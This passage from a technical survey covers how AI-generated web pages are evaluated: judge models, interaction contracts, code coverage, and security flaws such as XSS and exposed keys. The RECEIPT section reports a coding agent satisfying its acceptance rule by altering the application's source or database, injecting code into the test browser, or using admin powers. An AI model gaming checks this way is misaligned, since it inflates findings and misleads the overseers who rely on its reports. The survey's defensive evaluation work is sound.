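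Researchers have tried several remedies. *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Code Generation for Complex Interactive Webpages* (2026) includes only pages on which its agent could complete every planned action before the test began. This removes some errors but also excludes the pages that agents find hardest to use, and a model's copy of an easy page may still confuse the agent. *RefCraft* (2026) never counts a missing measurement as evidence of success, and AppEvalPilot scores an uncertain result as a failure. These rules keep an unfinished test from counting as a pass, but they can penalise a page for the tester's mistake. Reporting "could not test" as a separate result would avoid both problems, and a person could then check those cases.

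### When the judge misreads the evidence

A judge model can reach the wrong verdict even when the agent has done everything right. Peng and colleagues used 240 cases to measure which kinds of evidence their judge needed most. People had passed half of the cases and failed the other half, so guessing would have been right about 50% of the time.

| Evidence the judge received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
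| Everything | 87.5% |
| Everything except the screenshot | 78.3% |
| Everything except the source code | 67.5% |
| Everything except the hidden requirements | 63.8% |
| Everything except the record of the agent's actions | 55.0% |

A judge model needs both a record of what the agent did and the hidden requirements. Without the record, the judge was barely better than chance, even though it still had the code and a screenshot. Without the requirements, it was far too strict and passed only 30% of the pages that people had passed.

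*ArtifactsBench* also found that AI judges agreed more closely with human experts when given both code and screenshots. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 90.95% agreement with the code and all three screenshots, compared with 79.06% without images and 74.94% with only images.

The order in which a judge works can also affect its ratings. When Yang and colleagues had their system score the page after each action instead of at the end, its overall agreement with people fell from 61.6% to 40.6%. They suggest that an early score influences how the judge interprets what it sees later. *RefCraft* addresses a related risk by making the judge write down the requirement, the evidence and the difference between them before it chooses a rating.

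A judge might also give higher scores to pages from its own model family. Gemini was both the main judge and the top-ranked model in *ArtifactsBench*, and Claude Opus 4.5 had both roles in *WebCompass*. This doesn't prove bias in either ranking. A second judge from another company produced a largely similar ranking in *ArtifactsBench*, and most models in *WebCompass* were within one place of their human ranking. Hiding the name of the model that made the page, as *RefCraft* does, is still a sensible precaution, though it may not be enough if a judge scores its own family's style higher.

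### What agreement with people measures

Researchers usually validate these systems by comparing them with human evaluators. The results look very different, partly because the studies asked people different questions.

| Study | What the evaluators judged | Sample | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ArtifactsBench* | Which of two pages is better | 280 tasks, six models | Up to 90.95% |
| Bian and colleagues | Whether a test case passed | 49 applications | 92% |
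| Lei and colleagues | How well a page scored | 200 samples, including edits and repairs | Correlation of 0.93 for generated sites |
| Peng and colleagues | Whether a version of a page passed | 240 versions | 86.7% |
| Yang and colleagues | Which page is better overall | 132 requests, four models | 61.6% |

AppEvalPilot's 92% accuracy is the most direct evidence that an agent can tell whether a function works, although the paper's conclusion gives the accuracy as up to 87%. The human testers used AppEvalPilot's own test cases, so the figure doesn't measure how often the agent failed to test something. Bian and colleagues partly addressed this by having people separately score each application against its list of features. These scores had a correlation of 0.85 with the agent's, where 1 is perfect.

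The judge in *Cookie-Bench* isn't necessarily much worse than the others, despite its low figure. If people thought two pages were equally good and the system didn't call a tie, the comparison counted as a disagreement. On function alone, agreement was only 52.9%. People found it easier to say which page was better than to score each one, so some of the disagreement may come from the human ratings.

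People also disagree with one another, so a judge model can't be expected to match human opinion perfectly. In the study by Peng and colleagues, three evaluators' agreement was 0.78, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge's agreement with their majority verdict was 0.73 on a similar scale.

As a second form of validation, *ArtifactsBench* compares its ranking of models with one based on votes from WebDev Arena, a public website where people choose which of two generated pages they prefer. Its ranking was 94.4% consistent with WebDev Arena's, while that of an older benchmark, WebBench, was 69.4% consistent. This measure adds up how many places each model moves between the two rankings and converts the sum to a scale on which 100% means the same order. It doesn't measure how often the judge's verdicts on individual pages were correct.

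Voters may also choose a page without testing it, so a judge model could predict their votes correctly and still approve an offer box with a wrong total and a false deadline.

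## How much of a page's behaviour a test has checked

Someone who votes on a page without clicking anything has tested almost none of it, and a browser agent that clicks for nine minutes has tested only part of it. A tester can measure how much was checked by listing what the page is supposed to do and counting how many items the test confirmed. Another option is to measure how much of the page's code ran, but the two measures miss different faults.

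### Interaction contracts

*WebRISE* (Meng, Suo and colleagues, 2026) provides such a list, called an interaction contract, for each of 442 tasks. Each contract starts from the task's requirements. Across all the tasks, 2,276 requirements are explicit, meaning functions the user asked for, such as a search box. Another 2,995 are implicit, meaning things a user would expect without asking, such as a total that changes when an item leaves the cart.

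A language model turns the requirements into a graph with four parts:

G = (S, T, Φ, M)

- S is the set of states, which are stable situations a user can see, such as "two items in the list, total $42.00". A loading message is not a state, because it soon disappears.
- T is the set of transitions, the changes from one state to another that a user can bring about.
- Φ is the set of assertions, the observable facts that the test checks.
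- M is a map from each requirement to the transitions and assertions that test it.

Each transition has six parts:

t = (from, to, goal, P, A_dom, A_vis)

The first two are the states before and after the action. The goal is an instruction in plain language, such as "remove the desk lamp", and P holds any conditions the page must meet before the agent acts. A_dom contains assertions about the DOM. Some must be true for at least one moment during the action, so the test can catch a brief loading message, while others must be true after the page has settled. A_vis contains assertions about how the page looks before and after. Because the contract doesn't name any selectors, the same contract works for every model's version of the page.

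A program then works through the transitions:

1. It returns the page to the starting state by replaying steps that worked earlier. If it can't, it marks the transition as skipped.
2. It takes a screenshot and checks the conditions in P. If the page doesn't meet them, the transition fails.
3. A browser agent pursues the goal within a limited number of actions, while the program records changes to the DOM. If the agent can't finish, the program marks the transition as blocked.
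4. The program waits for the page to settle and takes another screenshot. A judge model answers yes, no or uncertain for each assertion.
5. The transition passes only if every answer is yes. The program saves the steps of a passed transition so that it can return to the new state later.

Three percentages summarise the results:

S% = 100 × states reached / all states

T% = 100 × transitions passed / all transitions

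R% = 100 × requirements satisfied / all requirements

*WebRISE* measures state reachability, transition validity and requirement coverage (R%). The initial state counts as reached if the page meets its starting conditions, and any other state counts only if a transition leading to it has passed. A requirement counts as satisfied only if every check linked to it passes. *WebRISE* also calculates R% separately for explicit and implicit requirements, as Re% and Ri%. It averages each percentage over tasks, so every task counts equally, however many transitions it has.

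Even with a contract, a page can fail only because the agent couldn't find or operate a control. The "blocked" label in *WebRISE* shows where this might have happened, but a blocked transition still lowers the page's score. *WebGrader* (2026), which also uses contracts, allows a verdict of "inconclusive".

### A contract for the Remove button

Suppose the owner of the offer box asked for visitors to be able to remove an item. That is the explicit requirement. An implicit one is that the total should always equal the sum of the remaining prices. A small contract for these two requirements could have four states and three transitions:

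| Transition | From | Goal | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | S0: lamp and notebook, $42.00 | Remove the lamp | S1: notebook, $12.00 |
| T2 | S0: lamp and notebook, $42.00 | Remove the notebook | S2: lamp, $30.00 |
| T3 | S1: notebook, $12.00 | Remove the notebook | S3: empty list, $0.00 |

Each transition has two assertions about the settled page. The item must be gone from the list, and the total must match the one in the last column.

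For T1, the agent clicks Remove next to the lamp. The lamp disappears, which satisfies the assertion about the list, but the total stays at $42.00, so the assertion about the total is false and T1 fails. T2 fails for the same reason. The program skips T3 because the offer box never reaches the state T3 should start from, a page with a notebook and a total of $12.00.

The page reached one of the four states and passed no transitions, so S% is 25 and T% is 0. Suppose the contract links the explicit requirement to the list assertions in T1 and T2, and the implicit requirement to all three assertions about the total. Then Re% is 100, Ri% is 0 and R% is 50. These figures help to locate the fault, because they show that the buttons remove items but the total doesn't update. A small fault can also lower T% sharply, since one missing line of code made every transition fail here.

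*WebRISE* gives a similar example from its tests, in which an agent unticked the only selected item in a shopping cart. On one model's page, the totals fell to zero and the checkout button stopped working, as they should. On another model's page, the tick disappeared, but the old prices stayed and the visitor could still check out.

This contract doesn't mention Checkout or the clock, so a page could pass it with a surprise fee and a false deadline.

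### How models did against their contracts

*WebRISE* gave 14 models each task in five forms: plain text, text with a layout outline, a rough sketch, a screenshot and a video. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed 65.6% of transitions and satisfied 66.3% of requirements when given videos, so about a third of the required behaviour was missing or wrong. With plain text, it passed 60.3% of transitions. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later tested the newer GPT-6 Astra, which passed 62.5% of transitions with plain text. It satisfied 78.9% of explicit requirements but only 57.7% of implicit ones.

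A page's appearance was a weak indicator of whether it worked. With outlined requests, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 80.8 out of 100 for appearance but passed only 15.5% of transitions.

On average, models satisfied 53.6% of implicit requirements when they had a video and 43.0% when they had only text. Some of that improvement is unsurprising, because each video showed a series of transitions from the contract, so the models had already seen some of the behaviour that the test would check.

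To find out how well contracts detect faults, the researchers added 25 faults to pages already validated against their contracts. The contracts revealed 16. For comparison, they ran checkpoint-style tests like those in *WebGen-Bench*, which check whether individual actions have the expected result. These tests revealed 8 faults if any answer other than a full yes counted as a detection, and 1 if only a clear no counted.

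The contracts detected 16 of the 25 faults and the checkpoint-style test flagged 8, but the two methods overlapped on only three. In the other 13 cases that the contracts detected, the checkpoint-style test had answered yes to everything. The checkpoint-style test also flagged five faulty pages that the contracts passed, so using both would have flagged 21 of the 25.

The faults that only the contracts revealed often affected something other than what the user had just changed. On one page, a prize wheel seemed to work every time, but the list of winnings kept only the latest prize. On another, editing one saved link silently damaged the addresses of the others. A test that checks only the latest prize or the edited link would pass both pages.

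The sample is small, and all 25 faults concerned the page's state, which the contracts were written to check. The detection rate also depends on which faults the researchers choose. When they compared judge models on a separate set of 100 faulty pages, the usual judge, GPT-5-mini, detected 95.

### When the contract is wrong

A contract can also fail a good page or pass a bad one. Meng and colleagues describe contracts that leave out a step the user must take first, and assertions that pass without testing the intended behaviour. They wrote contracts for a new set of tasks and had three models each build a page for every task. They kept a task only if all three pages passed at least 60% of its transitions, and two reviewers checked a sample by hand. This left 2,880 tasks. The 60% rule removes contracts that no page could satisfy, though it may also remove some that are just difficult. It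 can't catch assertions that are too easy to pass, so the manual check is needed for those.

Meng and colleagues used these contracts to train models, rewarding each page according to this formula:

reward = 0.50 T + 0.25 Re + 0.25 Ri

A higher contract score does not always mean a better page. Training a small Qwen model only to generate pages raised its average score on *WebRISE* from 30.2 to 36.9, but its accuracy on *WebGen-Bench* went from 23.5% to 23.0%. Training it to criticise and repair its own pages as well raised the scores to 41.5 and 38.9%. The result of this combined training is more convincing because the model also improved on *WebGen-Bench*, which was not used to reward it during training.

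### Counting the code that ran

*WebCraftBench* measures testing against the page's code. Before a test, a tool based on Istanbul, a widely used program for measuring coverage, attaches a counter to every JavaScript statement. The counter goes up each time the statement runs. The coverage so far is then:

coverage = 100 × statements that have run at least once / all statements

A browser agent explores the page as a software tester would, looking for functions and trying unusual inputs. It can't see the source code or the scoring criteria. If three actions in a row run no new code, a separate model reads the statements that haven't run and suggests in plain language what to try next. In the offer box, for example, if the agent had only removed items, the model might suggest pressing Checkout. Exploration ends after 100 steps, or earlier if the agent decides it has finished.

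After the test, a program merges near-identical recorded pages into single states and graphs how the agent moved between them. Judge models then give separate scores for appearance, usability and whether the page meets the request. For the last score, the judge must support each decision with evidence from the test, such as a recorded step or a screenshot.

Like other agents that explore without a checklist, this one may leave a working function untried. The judge then has no evidence that the function exists and may mark it as missing.

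The 369 requests came from users of an internal Tencent website that compares models. Half were no longer than 105 characters, and 63.4% left some details open. Three models drafted criteria for each request, one of them merged the drafts, and human experts checked the result. This produced 5,088 criteria, of which 2,706 concern functions, 1,447 content and 935 appearance.

The 17 models tested met between 87.2% and 97.6% of the functional criteria, while the best model in *WebRISE* passed two thirds of transitions. Some of the 17 were newer, and all of them worked through coding agents, which may explain part of the gap. The criteria are also broader. Each names a general property the page should have, whereas a transition fails if any of its assertions is false or uncertain. A pass rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how demanding the checks were.

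The researchers compared the scores with people's choices between two pages, and the two agreed on 168 of 197 pairs, or 85.3%. Agreement was 73.8% for the 65 pairs with the closest scores and 98% for the 50 pairs with scores furthest apart. In the one disagreement among those 50, the person chose an attractive game over a plainer Sudoku that worked, even though the game crashed when play began. The comparison tests the overall score, which includes appearance, so it doesn't show how often the judge was right about a particular function.

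### Code that no user can reach

*WebCraftBench* runs each page partly to avoid giving credit for functions that no user can reach. Suppose an online shop opens with a broken "Start shopping" button. Customers cannot reach the catalogue, the cart or the payment form, but the code for all three may be sound, so a judge reading it could mark them as present.

A fault that blocks access to everything behind it, such as an error on the opening page, leaves much of the code unused whatever the agent does. Low coverage can therefore alert a tester to this kind of fault. When the researchers inspected pages with less than 70% coverage, they typically found one.

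They also tested whether the suggestions helped, using 360 applications made by Claude Opus 5:

| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Median function coverage | 91.9% | 94.3% |
| Applications below 70% | 17 | 15 |
| Applications below 90% | 139 | 99 |
| Applications at 100% | 38 | 52 |

The suggestions helped most on applications the agent could already explore fairly well. They made little difference to those below 70%, as one would expect if broken pages were blocking the agent.

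These figures are for function coverage, the share of functions that ran at least once. A function counts even if the test skipped most of its statements, so statement coverage may have been lower. The researchers didn't report whether the extra coverage revealed more faults or made the scores more accurate.

### Full coverage of the offer box

The offer box is small enough to count by hand. Its script has 13 statements, including the bodies of the one-line functions.

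| What the tester has done so far | Statements run |
|---|---|
| Opened the page | 9 of 13 |
| Waited one second | 11 of 13 |
| Clicked one Remove button | 12 of 13 |
| Clicked Checkout | 13 of 13 |

Two clicks and a short wait give 100% coverage. But the tester has not reloaded the page or put any HTML in the name, and so has seen neither the restarting clock nor the security flaw. The wrong total and the late fee have both appeared on the screen, but the counters don't check whether numbers are correct, so someone still has to compare the total with the list.

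The Remove fault occurs because the model never wrote a line to recalculate the total. Counting executed statements cannot reveal this omission, because a missing line has no counter.

A tester could follow every transition in the Remove button's contract without pressing Checkout. The test would then cover 12 of 13 statements and miss the one that adds the fee. It therefore makes sense to run the contract and then look at any code it left unused. Neither study shows how many more faults this would find, because *WebRISE* doesn't measure code coverage and *WebCraftBench* has no contracts.

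Studies of other kinds of software also suggest that coverage is a poor guide to how many faults a test will find. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) had 11 language models write more than 100,000 tests for Java programs with known bugs. Coverage was a useful sign of quality when the models wrote tests for correct code, to catch bugs that later changes might introduce, but it was unreliable when the code might already contain a bug. A newly generated page is in the second situation, because nobody yet knows whether it works.

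*Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) compared coverage with mutation score, the share of small, deliberately added faults that a set of tests detects. Most of the tests ran nearly every line, but their mutation scores varied widely, and the correlation between coverage and mutation score was only 0.11. Both studies looked at tests of individual pieces of code rather than agents exploring a page, so the exact figures may not carry over.

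Testers can measure how many faults a test finds by running it on pages whose faults are already known. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with 102 generated applications in *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development*. The best model found, on average, 42.57% of the known bugs in each application.

### Combinations of settings

Even a test that runs every statement and checks every result can miss a fault, because statements can work separately and fail together. Suppose a shop charges $3 for gift wrapping and $8 for express delivery:

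```js
let extra = 0;
if (giftWrap) extra += 3;
if (express) extra = 8;
```

Testing gift wrapping alone gives a charge of $3, and testing express delivery alone gives $8. Both charges are correct, and together the two tests run every statement. But a customer who chooses both options pays $8 when they should pay $11, because the last line replaces the earlier charge instead of adding to it.

Each independent on–off switch on a page doubles the number of possible states, so a page with ten switches has 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A tester who starts with all ten off and turns them on one after another may run every statement in the code while seeing only 11 of those states. At ten seconds each, checking all 1,024 would take almost three hours. With twenty switches, there would be more than a million states, and checking them all would take about four months.

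Testers can find many faults without trying every combination of switches. For ten switches, six well-chosen settings cover all four on–off combinations of every pair. At least one of the six would have both gift wrapping and express delivery on, so a tester who knew the right price would find the fault. The six tests could still miss a fault that appears only with a particular combination of three switches.

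Writing a contract also involves choosing which combinations of operations to test. The instructions in *WebRISE* allow a transition to combine two or three operations if the aim is to test whether they interfere with one another. In one such test, the agent rotated an image and then cropped it, and the crop undid the rotation. But the average task has only about 12 transitions, so its contract can include few of the possible combinations.

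### Behaviour that appears only sometimes

Some faults don't appear every time, even when the tester does exactly the same thing. A search page might send two requests and show old results whenever the replies arrive in the wrong order. If a fault appears in a fraction p of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs all miss it is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

For a fault that appears in 2% of runs, the chance that 100 runs all miss it is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. The tester would need 149 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

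The formula works only if the runs are independent and resemble real use. A hundred runs in June will all miss a fee that the script adds only in December, and in a hundred runs on a fast office network, the replies may never arrive in the wrong order. More runs under the same conditions wouldn't help. A tester who notices the two requests in the script can delay the first reply, and may then see the fault in a single run.

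## Security flaws in generated scripts

Ordinary visits to the offer box wouldn't expose its security flaw, because people don't usually put HTML in their names. An attacker would, so a security tester has to consider any input someone could send to a page, including input its owner didn't imagine.

### How a name becomes code

The greeting in the offer box comes from two lines of its script:

```js
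const visitor = new URLSearchParams(location.search).get("name") || "you";
get("hello").innerHTML = "A special offer for " + visitor;
```

The name passes from the web address to the page like this:

1. Someone opens a link to the page. `location.search` contains the part of the address that starts at the question mark, so whoever wrote the link controls it.
2. `URLSearchParams` finds the value of `name` and turns any encoded characters, such as angle brackets, back into ordinary ones.
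3. The script joins the value to the greeting without checking it.
4. `innerHTML` tells the browser to read the result as HTML and add it to the DOM.

HTML in the name therefore creates new elements on the page. Browsers don't run a `<script>` element inserted through `innerHTML`, but an attacker can attach code to other elements, so the line is still unsafe. A flaw that lets an attacker's text run as code in another person's browser is called cross-site scripting, or XSS.

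The attacker's code can do whatever the page's own script can. It could change prices, read what the visitor types into a form, or send requests in the visitor's name if the visitor is logged in. A sandbox can limit the damage.

The repair replaces `innerHTML` with `textContent`:

```js
get("hello").textContent = "A special offer for " + visitor;
```

The browser now displays the whole greeting as plain text. Someone who opens the page with `?name=<b>Ana</b>` sees the tags on the screen instead of a name in bold. If a page needs formatted text from its users, such as comments with bold type, the script should pass the text through a sanitiser before displaying it. A sanitiser is a library that removes everything except a short list of harmless elements. React treats inserted values as text by default, so this flaw usually appears in React components only where the code inserts raw HTML.

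The offer box has this flaw even without a server, but each victim has to open the attacker's link. The flaw is more serious on a page that saves text and shows it to other people, because the attacker's code may run in the browser of everyone who opens the page. For example, a guest book that used the shared storage in Claude's artifacts would be at risk if it inserted messages as HTML.

### Secrets in the script

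A browser needs the whole script to run it, so anyone who opens a page can read the script. Suppose a shop owner wants a box that shows the weather, using a service that charges for each request and identifies customers by a secret key. If the page is a single file, the model can only put the key in the code that every visitor receives.

The weather box would work, but any visitor could copy the key and run up charges on the owner's account. Disguising the key in the code doesn't help, because the browser has to send the real key, and its developer tools show the request. The key should stay on a server that receives the page's request, adds the key and passes the request on. The server also needs a limit on requests, or visitors could run up the same bill without seeing the key. An owner who has already published a key should cancel it, since copies would still work after the key is deleted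 from the page.

Pages that use a hosted database often contain a key that only identifies the application. Publishing this key is safe as long as the database checks what each user is allowed to do.

### Permission checks in the browser

A generated page might use a line like this to keep visitors out of its administration panel:

```js
if (user.role === "admin") showAdminPanel();
```

This line keeps the page tidy but doesn't secure it, because visitors control their own browsers and can change the value of `user.role` or send the server the same requests that the panel would send. The server has to check every request itself. If Checkout in the offer box sent its total to the shop, a buyer could change the number first, so the shop's server would also need to recalculate the price.

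A page without a server can have a similar problem if it tries to hide something. For example, a quiz may contain its own answers, or a page may ask for a password before showing text that is already in the file.

In a 2025 incident, the databases behind sites generated by Lovable had insufficient row-level security, the rules that decide which rows of a table each user may read or change. Attackers could get other people's data without logging in, even if the site looked and worked exactly as its owner intended. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) cites the official vulnerability record, CVE-2025-48757, which has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

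Deng and colleagues also looked for flaws in 200 randomly chosen, publicly accessible web applications. All were open-source projects built with Claude Code or Lovable, and AI had written at least 90% of their code. They found 1,186 flaws, with at least one in 91% of the applications, and rated about two thirds of the flaws critical or high in severity. Broken access control, which includes missing permission checks, was one of the main problems. It exposed a large amount of customer information on one healthcare provider's platform. The 91% figure doesn't show that AI writes less secure applications than people do, because it doesn't include a comparison with similar applications written by people.

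### Missing and unsafe dependencies

A dependency is code written by someone else that a program needs. A single-file artefact may load a chart library from another address, while a larger application lists packages for an installer to download. Language models sometimes invent package names. The installation then usually just fails, but if an attacker has published a malicious package under the invented name, it succeeds and the attacker's code becomes part of the application.

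*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) describes generated code that relies on functions, settings or security mechanisms that do not exist or do not behave as the code assumes. It also mentions security functions that are only placeholders. For example, if the offer box passed the visitor's name through a `sanitize` function that returned it unchanged, the script would look safer but have the same flaw.

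A real library can be unsafe too, usually because the page uses an old version with a known flaw. Developers can check that a package exists, comes from the expected publisher and has no known problems. If a page loads a library from another address, the developer can add a fingerprint of the expected file to the HTML, and the browser will block any file that doesn't match.

It isn't clear how often generated applications have unsafe dependencies. *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (Andročec, 2026) checked the packages of 12 applications written by Claude Opus 4.8 and found none with a known vulnerability. The sample is small, and these checks can't detect a malicious package that nobody has reported.

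| Flaw | Can a single-file artefact have it? | Where to repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor text inserted as HTML | Yes, even without a server | In the script |
| Secret key in the code | Yes, if it uses an outside service | On a server |
| Permission check only in the browser | Only if it hides something or connects to a server or database | On the server or in the database |
| Missing or unsafe dependency | Yes, if it loads outside code | Where the page or application names the dependency |

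### Why a working page can be insecure

Functional tests check that a page works as intended, and a page with any of these flaws can still pass them. The weather box, for example, works because the key is in the script. To find the flaws, a tester has to try to make the page do something it shouldn't.

*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tests the same code for correctness and security. Its 392 tasks combine 28 scenarios with 14 programming frameworks. In each task, a model writes the backend of a web application, the part that runs on a server. The benchmark runs functional tests and then exploits, which are programs that carry out a particular attack, such as trying to make the application read a file outside its permitted folder. An application counts as correct and secure if it passes every functional test and no exploit succeeds.

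Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, gives the results on the *BaxBench* leaderboard on 4 October 2026 for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025:

| Security advice in the request | Correct | Correct and secure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 56.1% |
| Follow best practices | 84.7% | 66.1% |
| Avoid the specific weaknesses that the exploits test | 80.9% | 68.6% |

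When the request gave no security advice, about 35% of the working applications had an exploitable flaw. When it named the weaknesses to avoid, about 15% still did. Newer models may do better. The results are for backends, so they are weak evidence of how often single-file artefacts are insecure.

Stricter code can fail functional tests. Farinha gave Claude Opus 4.5 security requirements for each of the 28 scenarios. With the requirements, 18 of the 21 working applications resisted every exploit (86%), compared with 17 of 26 without them (65%), so the number that were both correct and secure rose by only one. One application failed because it required passwords of at least eight characters and the test used `pass1`. Others had real errors, including one that rejected every valid expression. Farinha wrote the security manual behind the requirements and ran each scenario only once, so the improvement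 needs independent confirmation.

### Exploits written by a model

Experts wrote the exploits in *BaxBench* by hand, which is slow. *AUTOBAXBUILDER* (von Arx, Mündler et al., 2026) instead uses GPT-5 to write new scenarios, functional tests and exploits. Several models write sample applications for a scenario, then GPT-5 looks for possible flaws in them and writes an exploit for each flaw. It then makes a second version of a sample application by adding or removing the flaw. The system keeps the exploit only if it succeeds against the version with the flaw and fails against the version without it.

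For the offer box, one version could use `innerHTML` and the other `textContent`. A test that flagged both would be detecting something other than the flaw, and the system would have to revise or discard it.

A new scenario costs less than $4 and takes about two hours to generate. A person then spends about 15 minutes checking it, whereas writing one by hand takes three hours.

When the researchers applied the system to the original *BaxBench* scenarios, it reported security flaws in more than twice as many applications as the experts' exploits did. They inspected all 71 new exploits and found only one unsound, so most of the additional findings were probably real. The new exploits still missed 164 insecure applications that the experts' tests had caught, mostly because they didn't check whether passwords were stored as plain text.

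The researchers also generated 40 new scenarios, called AutoBaxBench. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 83% of its applications correct but only 36% both correct and secure. That 36% fell to 25% on the ten hardest scenarios. On the original BaxBench, 81% of the same model's applications were correct and 60% were both correct and secure.

Endor Labs, a security company, found a similar gap in newer models with its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, which tests coding agents on real software tasks. In April 2026, the coding tool Cursor with GPT-5.5 had the best security score, 24.0%, and a functional score of 84.9%.

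### Three ways to count flaws

Researchers may count scanner warnings, working exploits, or the flaws that a language model reports after reading the code. These methods can give very different totals for the same application.

| Method | What it may overcount | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner warnings | Suspicious patterns that no attacker can use | Flaws that match none of its rules or depend on what the application is for |
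| Working exploits | Very little, if the test gives the attacker realistic powers | Attacks that nobody tried and pages the test didn't reach |
| Model review | Flaws that sound plausible but don't work | Flaws that the model overlooks |

### Counting scanner warnings

Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) used scanner warnings to study whether models repeat the same flaws. They had six models generate 1,050 programs, mostly from *WebGen-Bench* requests, and scanned them with CodeQL and Semgrep. They recorded which warnings tended to appear with which visible features. In applications by Claude Opus 4.5, for example, file uploads often came with warnings about XSS, and checkouts with warnings about database attacks.

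The researchers used these patterns to predict the warnings for new applications without looking at their code. On average, at least one prediction was right for up to 85.67% of the applications, even when the patterns came only from other types of application. Attackers and developers could both use such predictions to decide where to look first.

The study's labels are scanner findings, and the researchers say their predictions don't prove that anyone could exploit a flaw. The figure therefore measures how predictable the scanner's warnings are, not how many of the programs an attacker could break into.

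Andročec's study gives some idea of how much checking such warnings need. The tools produced 249 raw reports on the 12 applications. After merging duplicates, Andročec had 85 possible flaws and judged 75 of them to be real. One false alarm concerned a WordPress configuration file in an application that didn't use PHP, the language of WordPress. Of the 75 confirmed flaws, 48 were configuration problems, and some of these came from the test set-up Andročec used for every application. Only manual testing revealed the most severe flaw. Scanners have no information about a shop's rules, such as whether a buyer may change a price, so a person has to test whether the application enforces them.

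Scanners can also miss documented flaws. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) compared language models with the free edition of Semgrep on four WordPress plugins, each with a known flaw. Semgrep raised 19 other issues but found none of the known flaws. The models found three of the four, but not every time, and the best detection rate was 63%. Better rules might have helped Semgrep. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) likewise found that CodeQL covered only some of the types of weakness chosen for study.

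### Scanners and models on JavaScript

*Exploring Automated Vulnerability Identification in JavaScript Code Using Large Language Models* (Kaushik, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models and scanners named the type of flaw in 125 short pieces of JavaScript. Each piece had one of five types.

| Tool | Correct |
|---|---|
| Bearer (scanner) | 0% |
| NodeJSScan (scanner) | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 8% |
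| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 29% |
| GPT-4o mini | 34% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash after training on 1,000 examples | 60% |

The models, all of them now old, did better than the scanners, but not as well as the table might suggest. The five types were equally common, so random guessing would have been right 20% of the time. Every piece of code in the test had a flaw, so the scores also don't measure how often a tool would flag safe code.

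The test put the scanners at a disadvantage, as Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge. A scanner often has to trace data from where it enters a program to where it could do harm. Given only the line of the offer box that uses `innerHTML`, a scanner couldn't detect that `visitor` came from the web address. The complete file would give it both lines, so scanners should do better on single-file artefacts than they did in this test.

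*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) warns that results on single functions may not show how a vulnerability detection tool performs on a whole project, including how many false alarms it raises.

### Asking a model to review the code

Newer models can often find a flaw in code they have just written. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* by asking coding agents that had written a known flaw whether their code contained any bugs. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the flaw in 64.2% of cases, GLM 5.3 in 69.7% and GPT-6 Astra in 75.8%.

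The agents rarely mentioned the flaw without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user in 11.8% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Asking for a review is therefore worth the small effort. However, the tasks involved memory errors in C and C++, so the results may not carry over to JavaScript. They also don't measure false alarms, because the agents reviewed only code with a flaw.

In the audit by Deng and colleagues, two coding agents, each run with two sets of instructions, examined the 200 applications and made 11,150 reports. Removing duplicates and flaws that AI had not introduced left 2,125. Another agent then tried to confirm each one, partly by sending harmless test requests to the live application, and two people reviewed what was left. After these checks, 1,186 remained, or about 56%.

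Vercel's *DeepsecBench* gives each model a score that combines the share of flaws it finds with the share of its reports that are correct. In Vercel's published sample results, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked first with a score of 35.58. The run cost about $56 and took more than three and a half hours.

A judge model can also approve code it should have rejected. In one of Farinha's experiments, two programs did not run under the tests, but GPT-4o read their code and passed them on every security test.

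### Checking that the attacker's code runs

People testing for XSS often wrongly assume that text runs as code because it appears on the page. In the repaired offer box, HTML in the visitor's name still appears in the greeting, but only as text. *RECEIPT* (Lyu, Shieh and colleagues, 2026) found that a coding agent often made this mistake. When Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 looked for XSS in 50 open-source web applications and judged its own findings, only 10 of the 27 flaws it reported were real.

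Even if a finding is accepted only when the code runs in a browser, the agent could satisfy this rule without finding a flaw. In some cases it changed the application's source code or database, or put the code directly into the test browser. In others, it used an administrator's account to do something that administrators are allowed to do.

*RECEIPT* makes these shortcuts useless. It tests each finding on a fresh copy of the application, so earlier changes have no effect. The simulated attacker starts with no more than an attacker's normal permissions and can only send web requests. The simulated victim uses a separate browser and can only perform ordinary actions such as clicking and typing. A finding counts if the attacker's code runs in the victim's browser and reports a secret value created for that test.

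Lyu and colleagues added these rules one at a time on 27 of the applications:

| Rules for accepting a finding | Reports accepted | Real flaws |
|---|---|---|
| The agent decides | 11 | 5 |
| The code must run in a browser | 111 | 10 |
| The test also uses a fresh copy | 67 | 13 |
| The attacker and victim also have limited actions | 32 | 14 |
| The attacker and victim also have separate roles | 14 | 14 |

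With all the rules in place, *RECEIPT* confirmed 30 flaws in the full set of 50 applications, all of them real and 24 previously unknown. Three scanners that tested the same applications without their source code found no real flaws. They had trouble navigating the applications, and the most successful could use only 31 of the 50.

*RECEIPT* still misses many flaws. On 45 applications with a known XSS flaw, it found that flaw in 36% and a different one in another 13%. Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, argues that a search that finds nothing is weak evidence of security, because the most serious flaws often appear only under rare combinations of conditions. An attacker may also have a better model or search for longer. For a short script like the offer box, where a reader can follow every path from input to page, a search that finds nothing is stronger evidence when combined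 with a careful reading.

### Requests for secure code and later changes

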